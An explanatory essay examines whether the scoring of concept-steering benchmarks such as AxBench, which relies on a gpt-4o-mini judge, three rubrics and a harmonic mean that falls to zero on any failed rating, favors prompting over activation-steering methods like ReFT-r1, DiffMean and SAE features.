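# Does the scoring of concept-steering benchmarks favor prompting?

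## What do concept-steering benchmarks test, and why is their scoring in dispute?

A concept-steering benchmark measures how well different methods make a language model bring a chosen concept into its answer to an ordinary instruction. For example, the instruction might be to explain natural selection, and the concept might be the Golden Gate Bridge. A good response still explains natural selection in readable English but also mentions the bridge, perhaps as a landmark between two populations of birds. A response fails if it never mentions the bridge, however well it explains natural selection, or if it discusses only the bridge.

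You can get the bridge into the answer by asking for it in the prompt, or by changing the model's internal activations (the numbers from which it computes each next word) while it writes. Researchers call the second method activation steering. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known comparison of the two, and prompting came first by a wide margin. But a language model did the grading, and the formula that combined the grades lowers the score sharply for any single failure, so the scoring may account for some of the margin.

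The Golden Gate Bridge became a stock example in 2024, when researchers at the AI company Anthropic found a combination of neurons in their model Claude that activates in response to text about the bridge or pictures of it (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity*). Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that when the researchers turned up this activation, most replies mentioned the bridge, even when it was irrelevant. The model told users who asked how to spend $10 to drive across the bridge and pay the toll, and it answered a request for a love story with one about a car that longed to cross the bridge. The demonstration showed that changing activations can push a concept into text, but not whether this works better than a written request. Wu and colleagues built AxBench to make that comparison.

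### The methods under comparison

Prompting can be as simple as asking for the concept. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants a poem about baseball and writes "Write a poem about baseball". The prompting baseline in AxBench is a little more elaborate. OpenAI's small model gpt-4o-mini receives a short description of the concept, called the concept label, and writes a prompt that tells the model under test to work the concept into its responses. The experimenters put this prompt before the instruction and do not change the model's activations. For the label "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences", the prompt told the model to include the concept even where it seemed unrelated to the question, and suggested that a question about the weather could lead to the pleasures of a sunny day.

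Activation steering changes a language model's internal representations. As the model processes text, it represents each token (a word or a piece of one) as a long list of numbers, which it revises layer by layer. In the most common form of steering, the experimenter picks a layer and replaces the list *h* at each token with *h* + α*w*. Here *w* is the steering vector, a fixed direction that represents the concept, and α is the strength, which the experimenter sets through a number called the steering factor. Neuronpedia's *Steering*, a guide on a public website for exploring model internals, describes the same operation with a slider, where a positive strength adds the concept and a negative one removes it. Wu and colleagues found that responses became steadily less relevant to the instruction as the factor increased, for every steering method they tried.

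The steering methods that matter here differ mainly in where *w* comes from.

DiffMean takes the mean activation on texts that contain a concept and subtracts the mean on texts that do not. AxBench uses 72 example texts of each kind per concept, and gpt-4o-mini wrote the ones with the concept.

ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced along with the benchmark, learns its direction by training a single vector both to respond strongly to tokens that carry the concept and to make the example responses more probable when it is added to the activations. ReFT-r1 was the strongest steering method in the original results.

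A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns, without labels, to rebuild a model's activations from a small number of active units, or features. Each feature has its own direction, which can serve as a steering vector. Researchers work out what a feature seems to represent only after training, usually by having a language model read the texts that activate it and write a description. DiffMean and ReFT-r1 instead start with a concept and look for its direction, so the concept is right as long as the example texts are good. An SAE feature can score badly either because its direction steers poorly or because its description is wrong.

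The benchmark also includes fine-tuning baselines, which train on the example responses that contain the concept. Full supervised fine-tuning adjusts all of the model's weights, while LoRA trains a small set of additional weights. LoReFT is hard to classify because it leaves the weights unchanged and learns an edit to the activations within a small subspace. Wu and colleagues count it as fine-tuning, whereas *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the activation steering methods. If LoReFT counts as steering, the best steering method in AxBench trails prompting by much less.

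### The original AxBench results

AxBench covers four settings: layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B, and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B. Both are open models from Google, with about 2 and 9 billion parameters, in the versions trained to follow instructions. Each setting has 500 concepts, whose labels Wu and colleagues sampled from Neuronpedia's descriptions of SAE features for these models. Few are as tangible as a bridge, and "References to rental services and associated equipment" is fairly typical. The instructions come from Alpaca-Eval, a collection of test instructions for chat models.

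The judge, again gpt-4o-mini, gives each response a rating of 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency. The response's score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, or 0 if any of them is 0. The overall score is the average over responses, so it also runs from 0 to 2.

| Method | Type in AxBench | Mean of the four settings | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 |
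| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | Prompting | 0.894 | 1.075 |
| LoReFT | Fine-tuning | 0.741 | 0.777 |
| LoRA | Fine-tuning | 0.615 | 0.602 |
| ReFT-r1 | Steering | 0.543 | 0.630 |
| DiffMean | Steering | 0.239 | 0.322 |
| SAE | Steering | 0.165 | 0.191 |

(Full fine-tuning is missing from the table because Wu and colleagues ran it only on the smaller model, and there only on 20 concepts. It averaged 0.676.)

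In this table, prompting leads ReFT-r1 by 0.445 points and the SAE by 0.884 on the 9B model at layer 20, so an effect large enough to explain the first gap may be too small to explain the second. Prompting still scores well below the maximum. It averages about 1 on the larger model and less on the smaller one, and a response that gets a 1 on every rating scores 1 overall.

Prompting's lead also varies across models. On Gemma-2-2B at layer 10, LoReFT and prompting were effectively tied at 0.701 and 0.698, and ReFT-r1 was close behind at 0.633. Averaged over the two layers of each model, prompting's score rises from 0.71 on the 2B model to 1.07 on the 9B model, while ReFT-r1's falls from 0.57 to 0.52. The comparison is rough because the two models have different concept lists. Still, larger models usually follow prompts better, so one would expect this pattern if much of the score depends on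 that ability.

These results date from January 2025, and newer steering methods have since scored higher. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, report one that beats prompting in both settings they tested. AxBench's scoring is still in use, however. Heyman and Vandeputte reused its evaluation script, and Yang and colleagues use the same three ratings and the same harmonic mean to choose steering factors in their own, broader evaluation. Some benchmarks test other things, such as safety-related behavior (SteeringSafety) or control across 32 languages (CLaS-Bench), but a flaw in AxBench's scoring would affect much of the later work on open-ended concepts.

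### Three meanings of "favors prompting"

People who say a benchmark favors prompting may be making different complaints, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

The benchmark scores may contain **measurement error** if the judge rates equally good texts differently depending on which method produced them. Suppose people who don't know which response is which find a prompted and a steered response equally fluent, but gpt-4o-mini gives the prompted one a 2 and the steered one a 1. If this happens regularly, there is differential judge error, and part of the published gap is an artefact. A judge that is equally strict with all methods lowers every method's score without favoring any of them.

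AxBench's scoring is open to suspicion because gpt-4o-mini writes the steering prompts, writes the example responses from which the trained methods learn, and grades the results. *MetaSteer* (2026) singles out steering research as a field in which one model often both generates and evaluates outputs. It isn't obvious that this helps prompting, however. Gemma writes every response being graded, so gpt-4o-mini never grades its own prose. And if gpt-4o-mini gives higher scores to text that resembles its own, ReFT-r1 and the fine-tuned models could benefit too, since they train on such text.

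A blind human rating of prompted and steered responses side by side would settle the matter. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports a human study with nearly this design. In it, 23 people rated 296 responses on AxBench's three scales, seeing exactly the same text as the judge. The people and the judge ranked the five methods in the same order, although the judge scored fluency more strictly. Both gave the best method an overall score of 1.01, but the runner-up got 0.50 in one set of ratings and 0.66 in the other. The larger limitation is that none of the five methods was prompting, so the study cannot show whether the judge scores prompted text more leniently.

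Even if every rating is accurate, the benchmark could favor prompting by measuring qualities that prompting happens to be good at. A prompted model writes in its normal way, so it easily stays relevant and fluent. A steered model tends to become less relevant and less fluent as the concept gets stronger. Counting that damage is reasonable, since anyone who used the output would notice it. But giving equal weight to the ratings for concept, relevance and fluency is a design choice, and so is making the overall score zero when any one of them is zero. Different choices would give the same responses different scores.

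The score omits some things that people want from a control method. Heyman and Vandeputte point out that a prompt injection (hostile text that overrides the original request) can defeat prompting, and Yang and colleagues note that prompting has no explicit way to set the strength of a behavior. Steering might well score better on a benchmark that rewarded robustness or fine adjustment.

Scoring more qualities does not always favor steering, though. Yang and colleagues combined eleven measures of side effects, including mathematics, general knowledge, social bias and truthfulness. Some steering methods beat prompting on AxBench's overall score, but none of them expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects on the combined measure.

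Researchers can test whether the ranking of methods depends on how the score defines good steering by changing the weights or adding further qualities while keeping the responses and existing ratings fixed. A change in the ranking wouldn't make either version of the score wrong, and which one to prefer depends on what the method is for.

The protocol may also treat the methods unequally. The prompting baseline receives the concept's label in words, and the judge later uses the same label to look for the concept. An SAE feature is linked to that label only by an automatic description, which may be inaccurate. But steering has an advantage that prompting lacks, because Wu and colleagues choose the steering factor separately for each concept, using the judge's own scores on a set of practice instructions. The setup alone doesn't show which method benefits more overall.

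Preparing the methods on more equal terms and rerunning the comparison would test this. Jørgensen and Hansen did something like this for SAEs. They used forum posts that human users had tagged by topic to select and label features, and the SAE scores rose to near AxBench's reference score for LoRA, but prompting stayed ahead. Their concepts and procedure differ from the original ones, so the two sets of scores are not strictly comparable, but the result suggests that poor preparation had lowered the SAE scores considerably and that it explains only part of prompting's lead over them.

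One part of a benchmark can raise more than one of these complaints. The list of concepts, for example, can raise two, even when the judge makes no mistakes. If the list leans toward topics that are easy to request in words, the benchmark measures a narrower ability than its name suggests, which is a construct problem. If its labels misdescribe the SAE features, the SAE is tested against the wrong target, which is a protocol problem.

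### Is prompting an unfair baseline?

One objection concerns the prompt baseline rather than the scoring. Developers train chat models at great expense to follow prompts. A prompt that says "mention the bridge" benefits from that training, while a steering vector built from 144 example texts has nothing comparable behind it. Jørgensen and Hansen write that the prompt baseline "can seem unfair" for this reason, but accept that the result matters for most practical applications.

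The premise is right, and it probably explains part of the outcome. Yang and colleagues cautiously offer the same explanation for why prompting does better than steering vectors taken directly from activation statistics. But if instruction training makes the prompted response better, a careful human reader would agree with the judge, and the higher score reflects a real strength of prompting rather than a scoring error. The same training also helps the steered model, which has to answer the instruction too and would do so badly without that training.

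Repeating the comparison on a base model, which has not been trained to follow instructions, could show how much that training contributes to prompting's lead. The lead might shrink or disappear. If it did, we would know that it comes at least partly from the training, but the scores for instruction-trained models would still be valid.

The force of the objection depends on what one wants to learn. Wu and colleagues set out to assess whether steering is a viable alternative to existing ways of controlling a model. Prompting is the obvious competitor for that purpose, and leaving it out because it is too strong would defeat the exercise. Interpretability researchers often want to know whether a direction inside the model really represents a concept. They can learn little about that from a method losing to a prompt. AxBench has a second test that comes closer, in which each method has to detect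 whether a text contains the concept. DiffMean came first, with a mean AUROC of 0.942 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing), slightly ahead of the 0.929 that gpt-4o-mini reached when asked to rate the text. Yet DiffMean's steering score is barely more than a quarter of prompting's, so a direction can evidently carry a good deal of information about a concept and still be a poor tool for getting that concept into an answer.

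## How does AxBench rate a single response?

In one example from the prompting baseline, the Alpaca-Eval instruction is to explain natural selection and how it contributes to the evolution and adaptation of species. The concept label is "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences". Gemma-2-9B receives the steering prompt followed by the instruction and writes up to 128 tokens, or about a hundred words. The response compares nature to a master artist with a chisel, describes birds whose beaks suit different foods, and stops mid-sentence at "It's a beautiful" because it reaches the token limit.

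Wu and colleagues then send this text to gpt-4o-mini in three separate calls, one for each rating, so the judge cannot base one rating on another. The judge must write a short explanation before it gives each number. Wu and colleagues say this worked much better than asking for the number directly, but they give no figures for the comparison.

AxBench runs the judge at temperature 1.0, so its output is partly random. The same response could get a 1 on one call and a 2 on the next. Averaging over many responses reduces this noise, but a single rating remains noisy.

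| Rating | What the judge receives | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concept | Concept label and response | Concept absent | Somewhat present, but minimal or awkward | Fuller and more effective, with "more natural integration" |
| Instruct | Instruction and response | Unrelated | Related in topic, but only minimally or indirectly | Clearly and directly related |
| Fluency | Response alone | Highly unnatural, for example incomprehensible or repetitive | Noticeable errors or awkward phrasing | Fluent and almost perfect |

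None of the three templates has a slot for the steering factor or the method's name. If the judge rates prompted text more leniently, the cause must be something in the text itself.

The concept call also leaves out the instruction, so its score can't reflect whether the concept would have come up without steering. One of the benchmark's labels is "Scientific terms related to research findings and their implications", and an ordinary, unsteered explanation of natural selection might well get a point for that. Every method gets such points, but they matter most for a method that barely changes the output.

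### The concept rubric

The instructions for the concept rating conflict. Wu and colleagues tell the judge to consider only whether the concept is clearly incorporated, "without regard for grammar or logical coherence". But they also ask it to note awkward incorporations, define a rating of 1 partly by awkwardness, and reserve a 2 for more natural integration. It is hard to see how a judge could assess whether a concept fits naturally into a passage while ignoring its grammar and logic.

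As a result, fluency can affect the score twice. "Awkward phrasing" is also a reason to give a 1 on fluency, so a single clumsy sentence about the concept can lower both ratings by a point. This could hurt steering more than prompting, because strong steering tends to damage the prose. Prompting can also produce awkward sentences, because the steering prompt asks for the concept even where it doesn't fit. A judge that takes off the point in either case is following its instructions, so any disadvantage to steering here comes from the choice of what to measure, not from judge error.

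Because the judge isn't given the question, it can only assess how well the concept fits the rest of the response. The concept "enjoyable experiences" fits well in a passage about nothing but picnics and laughter. Heavy steering can therefore score well on this rating with text that ignores the question, and only the instruct rating can penalize that.

Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, adapted AxBench's rubrics to check whether their steering vectors worked. On their scale, a 1 means a passing mention, an indirect allusion or a one-sentence aside, and a 2 means that the concept is a central or recurring feature of the response. The scale doesn't mention naturalness. They tested only difference-of-means vectors, with no prompting baseline, so their scores don't show whether the new wording would narrow prompting's lead. Rating AxBench's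 existing responses again with this rubric would be an easy way to find out.

Some later papers leave out naturalness when they describe the concept rating. Yang and colleagues, whose judge is also gpt-4o-mini, call the three levels no, partial and clear expression of the concept. *Steerable by Design* (2026), which uses the same rubric with the newer judge gpt-5.6-luna, summarizes them as absent, mentioned and clearly incorporated. Readers of these summaries would think the concept score is a purer measure of concept presence than it is under AxBench's wording.

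### The instruct rubric

For the instruct score, Wu and colleagues tell the judge to consider only how closely the response and the instruction are related in topic, "regardless of grammar, coherence, or informativeness". This is a much easier standard to meet than doing what the user asked, which is what the score's name suggests it measures.

A response could claim that giraffes chose to grow longer necks and passed that choice on to their offspring. This is wrong, but it qualifies for a 2 because it is plainly about natural selection and evolution. A paragraph that repeats for a hundred words that natural selection is an important process in biology also qualifies for a 2. Even a refusal might score above 0 if it names the topic.

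*MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark that keeps the three ratings but uses an open Qwen model as judge, calls this rating "instruction following". *Steerable by Design* describes it as whether the reply addresses the instruction. Both descriptions imply a stricter test than whether the reply is related to the instruction's topic.

Cowley and colleagues changed the rubric to score whether the response attempts the task, with a 0 for one that refuses without engaging. But they also tell the judge not to score the quality of the answer, so the giraffe explanation would still get a 2. Yang and colleagues keep the relatedness rating and add IFEval, an established test of instruction following with its own prompts, as a separate measure that doesn't count toward their AxBench-style overall score.

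This leniency probably doesn't help prompting. If steering makes a model's answers less accurate or less useful but leaves them on topic, AxBench doesn't penalize it. A stricter rubric would also lower the scores of prompted responses, since a model of 2 billion parameters makes plenty of mistakes even without steering. But there is no obvious reason to expect it to lower them more than the scores of steered responses.

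### The fluency rubric

To rate fluency, the judge receives only the response, and Wu and colleagues tell it to disregard completeness, relevance, informativeness and "coherence with any broader context". Ignoring completeness makes sense because the experimenters cut responses off at 128 tokens, so most long responses would otherwise lose a point for a missing ending, whichever method produced them.

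All three templates call the response a "sentence fragment", which doesn't fit a response of several paragraphs with headings and bullet points. Cowley and colleagues rewrote the rubrics partly for this reason. AxBench's only guidance on unfinished responses is the word "completeness", whereas the new rubrics specify that a response may stop mid-sentence because of the token limit and can still get a 2, but that text that breaks off mid-word gets a 0.

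The rubric gives repetition as an example of what deserves a 0, so the way Gemma generates text can affect the score. Wu and colleagues sample at temperature 1.0 with no penalty for repeated tokens, whereas much of the earlier work on steering adds one. They argue that ordinary users don't apply such penalties, so a fair test shouldn't either. This is reasonable, but it means that no penalty helps a steered model escape a loop, and the repetition counts fully against its fluency rating.

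### Why there are three ratings

Wu and colleagues first tried giving the judge the instruction, the concept and the response in a single prompt. This did not work well because the judge usually did not penalize a response for missing the concept as long as it followed the instruction.

Because of that flaw, the combined prompt would have given a high score to very weak steering, which leaves Gemma's normal answer almost intact. Asking about the concept separately lowers that score, but it also lowers the score of a prompt that the model doesn't follow.

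Without the fluency rating, a method could score well by producing unreadable scraps of text related to both the concept and the instruction. The other two ratings can't be relied on to catch this, because the judge is told to ignore grammar and coherence when giving them.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* also rates each quality in a separate call and notes that no rating can then depend on another. This keeps a bad impression on one scale from affecting the rest. But two calls can each take off a point for the same awkward mention of the concept, because neither has access to the other's rating.

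### The printed examples

The March 2025 version of the AxBench paper shows six responses to the natural-selection instruction, all for the "positive sentiments" label and from Gemma-2-9B at layer 20. The last row uses a supervised steering vector (SSV), a method that learns a single vector by making the example responses more probable.

| Method | Steering factor | Content of the response | Concept | Instruct | Fluency |
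| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | None | Nature as an artist; birds with different beaks | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| SAE | 4.0 | Natural selection as a successful event with happy attendees | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| ReFT-r1 | 1.0 | A joyful meadow full of colorful birds | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.2 | Natural selection as a playground game | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| ReFT-r1 | 1.2 | Sun, laughter and a picnic | 0 | 2 | 1 |
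| SSV | 0.2 | Gibberish with scattered happy words | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The prompted response explains that birds with useful beaks find more food and have more offspring, so their traits become more common. This explanation justifies the 2 for relevance. The only positive sentiment is a warm tone and a few words such as "fascinating" and "beauty", and the response doesn't describe anyone enjoying an experience, so a 1 for the concept seems right.

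The SAE response opens by calling natural selection "a resounding success" and then praises the participants for their energy and enthusiasm. It uses some relevant terms, such as variation and adaptability, but otherwise reads like a report on a staff event. The ReFT-r1 response at factor 1.0 has a title about how natural selection shapes evolution, but most of it is about sunsets, birdsong and shared moments. A relevance score of 1 is fair for both responses, and perhaps generous for the SAE's.

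The concept ratings are harder to accept. All three responses got a 1, although the two steered ones are full of positive sentiment and the prompted one has only a little. The judge may have rated the steered responses low for being unnatural, as the rubric allows, but Wu and colleagues don't print its explanations. With the printed ratings, the harmonic mean is 1.5 for the prompted response and 1.2 for the ReFT-r1 response. If the ReFT-r1 response had received a 2 for the concept, it would have scored 1.5 as well.

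Wu and colleagues chose these responses, one per method, as illustrations, so we can't tell much from them about how often the concept rating is wrong or which method its errors favor. They do show that a three-point scale is coarse, because a passing cheerful tone and a whole paragraph of joy can get the same score.

The fluency ratings mostly follow the rubric. The judge is instructed to ignore completeness, and the first three responses all get a 2 even though they break off mid-sentence. The playground response gets a 1, although its prose has no obvious errors. It stops just after the number of a new list item, so the judge may have counted the cut-off against it despite the instruction. The lower rating could also be ordinary variation between calls.

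The judge gave SSV's gibberish a 1 for the concept because of phrases like "a good time" and "happy", so it followed the instruction to ignore grammar here. It gave the response 0 on the other two ratings, which are meant to catch such failures.

The picnic response does not match its printed ratings. Wu and colleagues' caption accurately describes it as an example of strong steering that produces fluent but irrelevant text. The response never mentions natural selection and is almost entirely about enjoyable experiences. Under the rubrics, it should get a 0 for relevance and a 1 or 2 for the concept, but the printed ratings are 2 for relevance and 0 for the concept.

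They are also identical to the ratings of the playground response printed just before it, where a missing concept and a relevant answer make sense. The most likely explanation is therefore a copying error in the appendix. Otherwise, gpt-4o-mini found no positive sentiment in a passage about joy and a clear link to natural selection in a passage about a picnic. Those would be serious errors on two separate calls, and together they would have to match the neighboring ratings by coincidence.

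It isn't possible to tell which it was from the printed numbers alone. The response's overall score would be 0 either way, because both the printed ratings and the ones it seems to deserve include a zero.

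## What does the harmonic mean reward and punish?

AxBench turns the concept, instruct and fluency ratings of a response (*c*, *i* and *f*) into a single score:

score = 3 / (1/*c* + 1/*i* + 1/*f*), or 0 if any rating is 0

The harmonic mean is best known from the F1 score, which combines a classifier's precision and recall. In an ordinary average, a high rating can make up for a very low one. It does so much less in the harmonic mean, which is 0 if any rating is 0.

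Only five scores are possible. Three 2s give 2, two 2s and a 1 give 1.5, one 2 and two 1s give 1.2, and three 1s give 1. The other 19 of the 27 combinations of ratings include at least one 0, so they score 0.

The steps between these scores are uneven. If a response has a 2 on every rating and one rating drops to 1, the score falls by 0.5. If that rating then drops to 0, the score falls by another 1.5. If a second rating drops to 1 instead, the score falls by only 0.3, and a third drop to 1 lowers it by 0.2. So a drop from 2 to 1 never lowers the score by more than 0.5, while a drop to 0 lowers any nonzero score by at least 1.

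Under the harmonic mean, an awkward sentence that loses one point each for concept and fluency lowers the score from 2 to 1.2. An excellent explanation of natural selection that never mentions the bridge gets 0, the same as gibberish.

### What an average says about failures

Wu and colleagues compute the harmonic mean for each response before averaging, so the overall score also reflects failures. Jørgensen and Hansen describe the same order when they write out the formula, and *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), which borrows the scheme to test steering directions, follows it too.

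The AxBench paper doesn't specify the score when a rating is 0, which would make the formula divide by zero. The harmonic mean approaches 0 as any one rating does, so 0 is the natural score, and Cowley and colleagues state this rule in their adaptation as a "zero gate". The published averages also imply such a rule, because a response with no zero ratings scores at least 1, and the SAE could not have averaged 0.191 unless most of its responses scored 0.

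We can use this to estimate how often each method failed. Suppose a share *p* of a method's responses has no zero. Each of those responses scores between 1 and 2 and the rest score 0, so the average score *M* lies between *p* and 2*p*. This means *p* lies between *M*/2 and *M*, and it can't exceed 100%.

The shares below are arithmetic from the published averages for Gemma-2-9B at layer 20. Wu and colleagues don't report them.

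| Method | Overall score | Share of responses with no zero |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 1.075 | At least 54% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 32 to 63% |
| DiffMean | 0.322 | 16 to 32% |
| SAE | 0.191 | 10 to 19% |

At least four in five SAE responses received a zero on at least one criterion, compared with fewer than half of the prompted responses. Prompting's average score is 5.6 times the SAE's. Better prose or a fuller treatment of the concept can at most double the score of a response with no zeros, so prompting must have avoided zeros at least 2.8 times as often.

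The bound is less conclusive for ReFT-r1, because its range overlaps with prompting's between 54 and 63%. The two methods could have failed equally often, but only if prompting's successful responses averaged at least 1.7 and ReFT-r1's at most about 1.2, which is unlikely. If both averages were 1.5, 72% of prompting's responses and 42% of ReFT-r1's would have succeeded.

The overall score therefore depends mostly on how often a method avoids a zero on any rating, and less on how well it does the rest of the time. Prompting also gets zeros fairly often. Its score of 0.698 on Gemma-2-2B at layer 10 means that at least 30% of the prompted responses there had one. The average doesn't show which rating was zero, but it was most likely the concept rating, since a small model may well ignore an odd request and answer normally.

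A few concepts on which prompting does extremely well could also raise its average. Wu and colleagues check for this with a win rate, the share of concepts on which a method's overall score beats the SAE's, with ties counted as half a win. At layer 20 of the larger model, the win rate is 97.6% for prompting, 83.6% for ReFT-r1 and 64.3% for DiffMean. Prompting's lead over the SAE is therefore spread across nearly all the concepts.

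DiffMean's win rate looks modest for a method with 1.7 times the SAE's score, and ties may be part of the reason. Each concept's score is based on only five test responses. If the SAE's zeros fell at random, all five responses would score zero on between a third and three fifths of the concepts. DiffMean would tie on those concepts if all five of its responses scored zero too.

### The penalty for unevenness

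Two methods can have the same average ratings but very different overall scores. This calculated example lists the ratings in the order concept, instruct, fluency.

| What the method produces | Average ratings | Overall score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always (1, 2, 2) | 1, 2, 2 | 1.5 |
| Half (2, 2, 2), half (0, 2, 2) | 1, 2, 2 | 1.0 |
| Always (1, 1, 2) | 1, 1, 2 | 1.2 |
| Half (2, 2, 2), half (0, 0, 2) | 1, 1, 2 | 1.0 |
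| Half (0, 2, 2), half (2, 0, 2) | 1, 1, 2 | 0 |

A method that always mentions the bridge briefly scores 1.5, while one that works it in very well half the time and omits it otherwise scores 1.0.

In the last row, half the responses ignore the concept and the other half ignore the instruction. The method scores 0, although its average ratings match those of a method that scores 1.2. Readers therefore can't tell from the three averages alone how many responses were usable, because that also depends on whether the failures occur in the same responses.

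Activation steering is prone to this last pattern because it uses one factor per concept for every test instruction. A question about holidays needs only a slight push toward "enjoyable experiences", while a request to explain natural selection needs a stronger one. A factor large enough for the explanation may make the concept overwhelm the holiday answer, while one small enough for the holiday answer may leave the concept out of the explanation.

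The printed ReFT-r1 responses suggest that the usable range of factors can be narrow. The concept was missing at a factor of 0.2, and the biology was gone at 1.2. If another instruction needed a factor of 1.2 before the concept appeared, no single setting would suit both, though three hand-picked responses can't show how common this is.

Some broader evidence suggests that instructions matter this much. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026), which proposes its own steering method and grades it with AxBench's templates, reports that in every run with reasonable performance, scores varied more between instructions within a concept than between concepts. This fits the explanation above but doesn't prove it, because a scale on which a one-point drop in a rating can lower the score by 1.5 will produce large differences between responses anyway, as will random sampling and a noisy judge.

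The same problem can arise within a single response. Heyman and Vandeputte fed a model the same response with and without a steering prompt, then subtracted one set of activations from the other. They found that the prompt changes the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others. The usual steering vector, by contrast, pushes as hard on the words that explain how traits spread through a population as it does where a cheerful aside would fit.

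Prompting has an advantage here that comes from the method rather than the judge, because the model can use its reading of the instruction to decide where the concept belongs and how much of it to include. But a prompt can also produce all-or-nothing results if the model follows it for some instructions and ignores it for others. Wu and colleagues don't publish the distribution of ratings, so we can't tell how much of prompting's lead comes from steadier ratings and how much from a higher average.

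Someone who can generate several answers and keep the best might even prefer the uneven method. If it succeeds half the time at random, three attempts give it an 88% chance of at least one perfect response. The method that always scores (1, 2, 2) never produces one. Retrying doesn't help if the failures depend on the instruction, because another attempt with the same steering factor would mostly fail again.

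### Other ways to combine the same ratings

Other familiar rules, such as the geometric mean and the minimum, impose large penalties much as the harmonic mean does. The geometric mean is the cube root of the product of the three ratings, and the minimum is the lowest of them.

| Ratings, in any order | Harmonic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum | Arithmetic mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
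| 1, 2, 2 | 1.5 | 1.59 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 1, 1, 2 | 1.2 | 1.26 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 2, 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |
| 0, 0, 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |

The geometric mean is never more than 6% above the harmonic mean. On Gemma-2-9B at layer 20, switching to it would raise ReFT-r1's score from 0.630 to at most 0.667, while prompting already scores 1.075 with the harmonic mean. The change could not put ReFT-r1 ahead of prompting in any of the four settings.

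The minimum penalizes small flaws more than the harmonic mean does, giving each response between two thirds of its harmonic mean and the full amount. In the same setting, prompting would fall to 0.717 at worst and ReFT-r1 would stay at 0.630 at best, so prompting would still rank higher whatever the individual ratings were. On the smaller model the order could reverse at layer 10, where prompting could fall to 0.465 while ReFT-r1 kept its 0.633. That would require nearly all of prompting's successful responses to have exactly one 1 and all of ReFT-r1's to have either no 1s or only 1s, which is far-fetched.

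The arithmetic mean is the only rule in the table that changes the results substantially, because a single zero no longer makes the whole score zero. An unsteered answer rated (0, 2, 2) scores 1.33, the same as the ReFT-r1 response about the joyful meadow, which is rated (1, 1, 2) and contains some of the concept.

The effect would be worse once the experimenters used this score to select steering factors. Any steering method could score about 1.33 by using a factor weak enough to leave the model's normal answer intact. All the steering methods would then score between roughly 1.33 and 2, so prompting's lead over the SAE, now 0.884, would fall to at most about 0.67, even if steering were no better at adding concepts.

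Another objection to the rule about zeros is that the scale's numbering is arbitrary. The judge chooses between three descriptions, and "concept absent" doesn't have to be scored 0. If the same levels were numbered 1, 2 and 3, the harmonic mean would fall gradually instead of dropping suddenly to the minimum. An unsteered answer would score 1.8 out of 3, which is 40% of the way from the worst possible score to the best.

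The harmonic mean treats its inputs as quantities with a true zero, like speeds or proportions, but the judge's ratings are only ordered labels. The severity of AxBench's score therefore comes from the decision to count the lowest rating as zero, since a single zero makes the whole score zero. That decision isn't necessarily a bad one, but it needs its own justification.

### Reporting the concept and the damage separately

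One way to avoid the decision is not to combine all the scores into one number. *Steerable by Design* presents Mancelle-3B, a language model with a built-in control channel, and compares it with other methods on 100 AxBench concepts with 10 instructions each. The main comparison plots the concept score against quality, which is the harmonic mean of the instruct and fluency scores. It covers 12 steering strengths, so a method with adjustable strength appears as a curve.

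This scheme places an unsteered answer at the corner of the plot with no concept and full quality, instead of giving it a 0. As the steering strength increases, a good method adds much more of the concept with little loss of quality, while a poor one loses quality before the concept appears.

A low overall score in AxBench could mean that a method is too weak to introduce the concept, or that it introduces the concept but ruins the text. The curve distinguishes these cases. When the researchers used DiffMean to steer a fine-tuned version of the open model Pythia-2.8B, it came close to Mancelle-3B's concept scores, but only at strengths where text quality had collapsed. Prompting two stronger models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and SmolLM3-3B, gave concept scores comparable to Mancelle-3B's with better overall quality. DiffMean's direction can therefore produce the concept, and a researcher who wants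 to improve the method needs to reduce the damage to the text.

Wu and colleagues also published a plot of this kind, showing the concept score against the instruct score but leaving out fluency. Among the steering methods, ReFT-r1 had the highest concept score at every level of the instruct score, so its lead doesn't depend on how one weighs the two. In later layers, the concept score more or less kept rising as the steering factor grew. In earlier layers, it rose and then fell, so beyond a certain strength the response lost both the concept and the topic, and those settings aren't worth using under any weighting.

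The same reasoning applies to prompting, which has no strength setting in AxBench, so it gives a single point. If that point has more of both concept and quality than every point on a steering curve, prompting is better for anyone who cares only about these two. If the curve passes above the point somewhere, the better choice depends on how much quality the user will give up.

Yang and colleagues draw similar curves for their wider set of side effects. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas, 2026) also measures success and side effects separately, on a task that needs no judge. The models write out a path through a grid with walls, and a simple program can check whether the path is valid and, for example, short. The paper measures side effects by how far steering shifts the probabilities of the next token. When the researchers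 edited the model's main stream of activations, the shift grew rapidly with steering strength while success improved less and less. Editing only the attention queries, which govern what each token draws from the earlier text, achieved comparable success with a much smaller shift.

This measure is objective, but a large shift in probabilities isn't necessarily damage. Steering has to change the probabilities to work, and a large shift may simply mean that the model is now writing about the requested concept. Relevance and fluency ratings are noisier, but they better reflect the problems a reader would mind.

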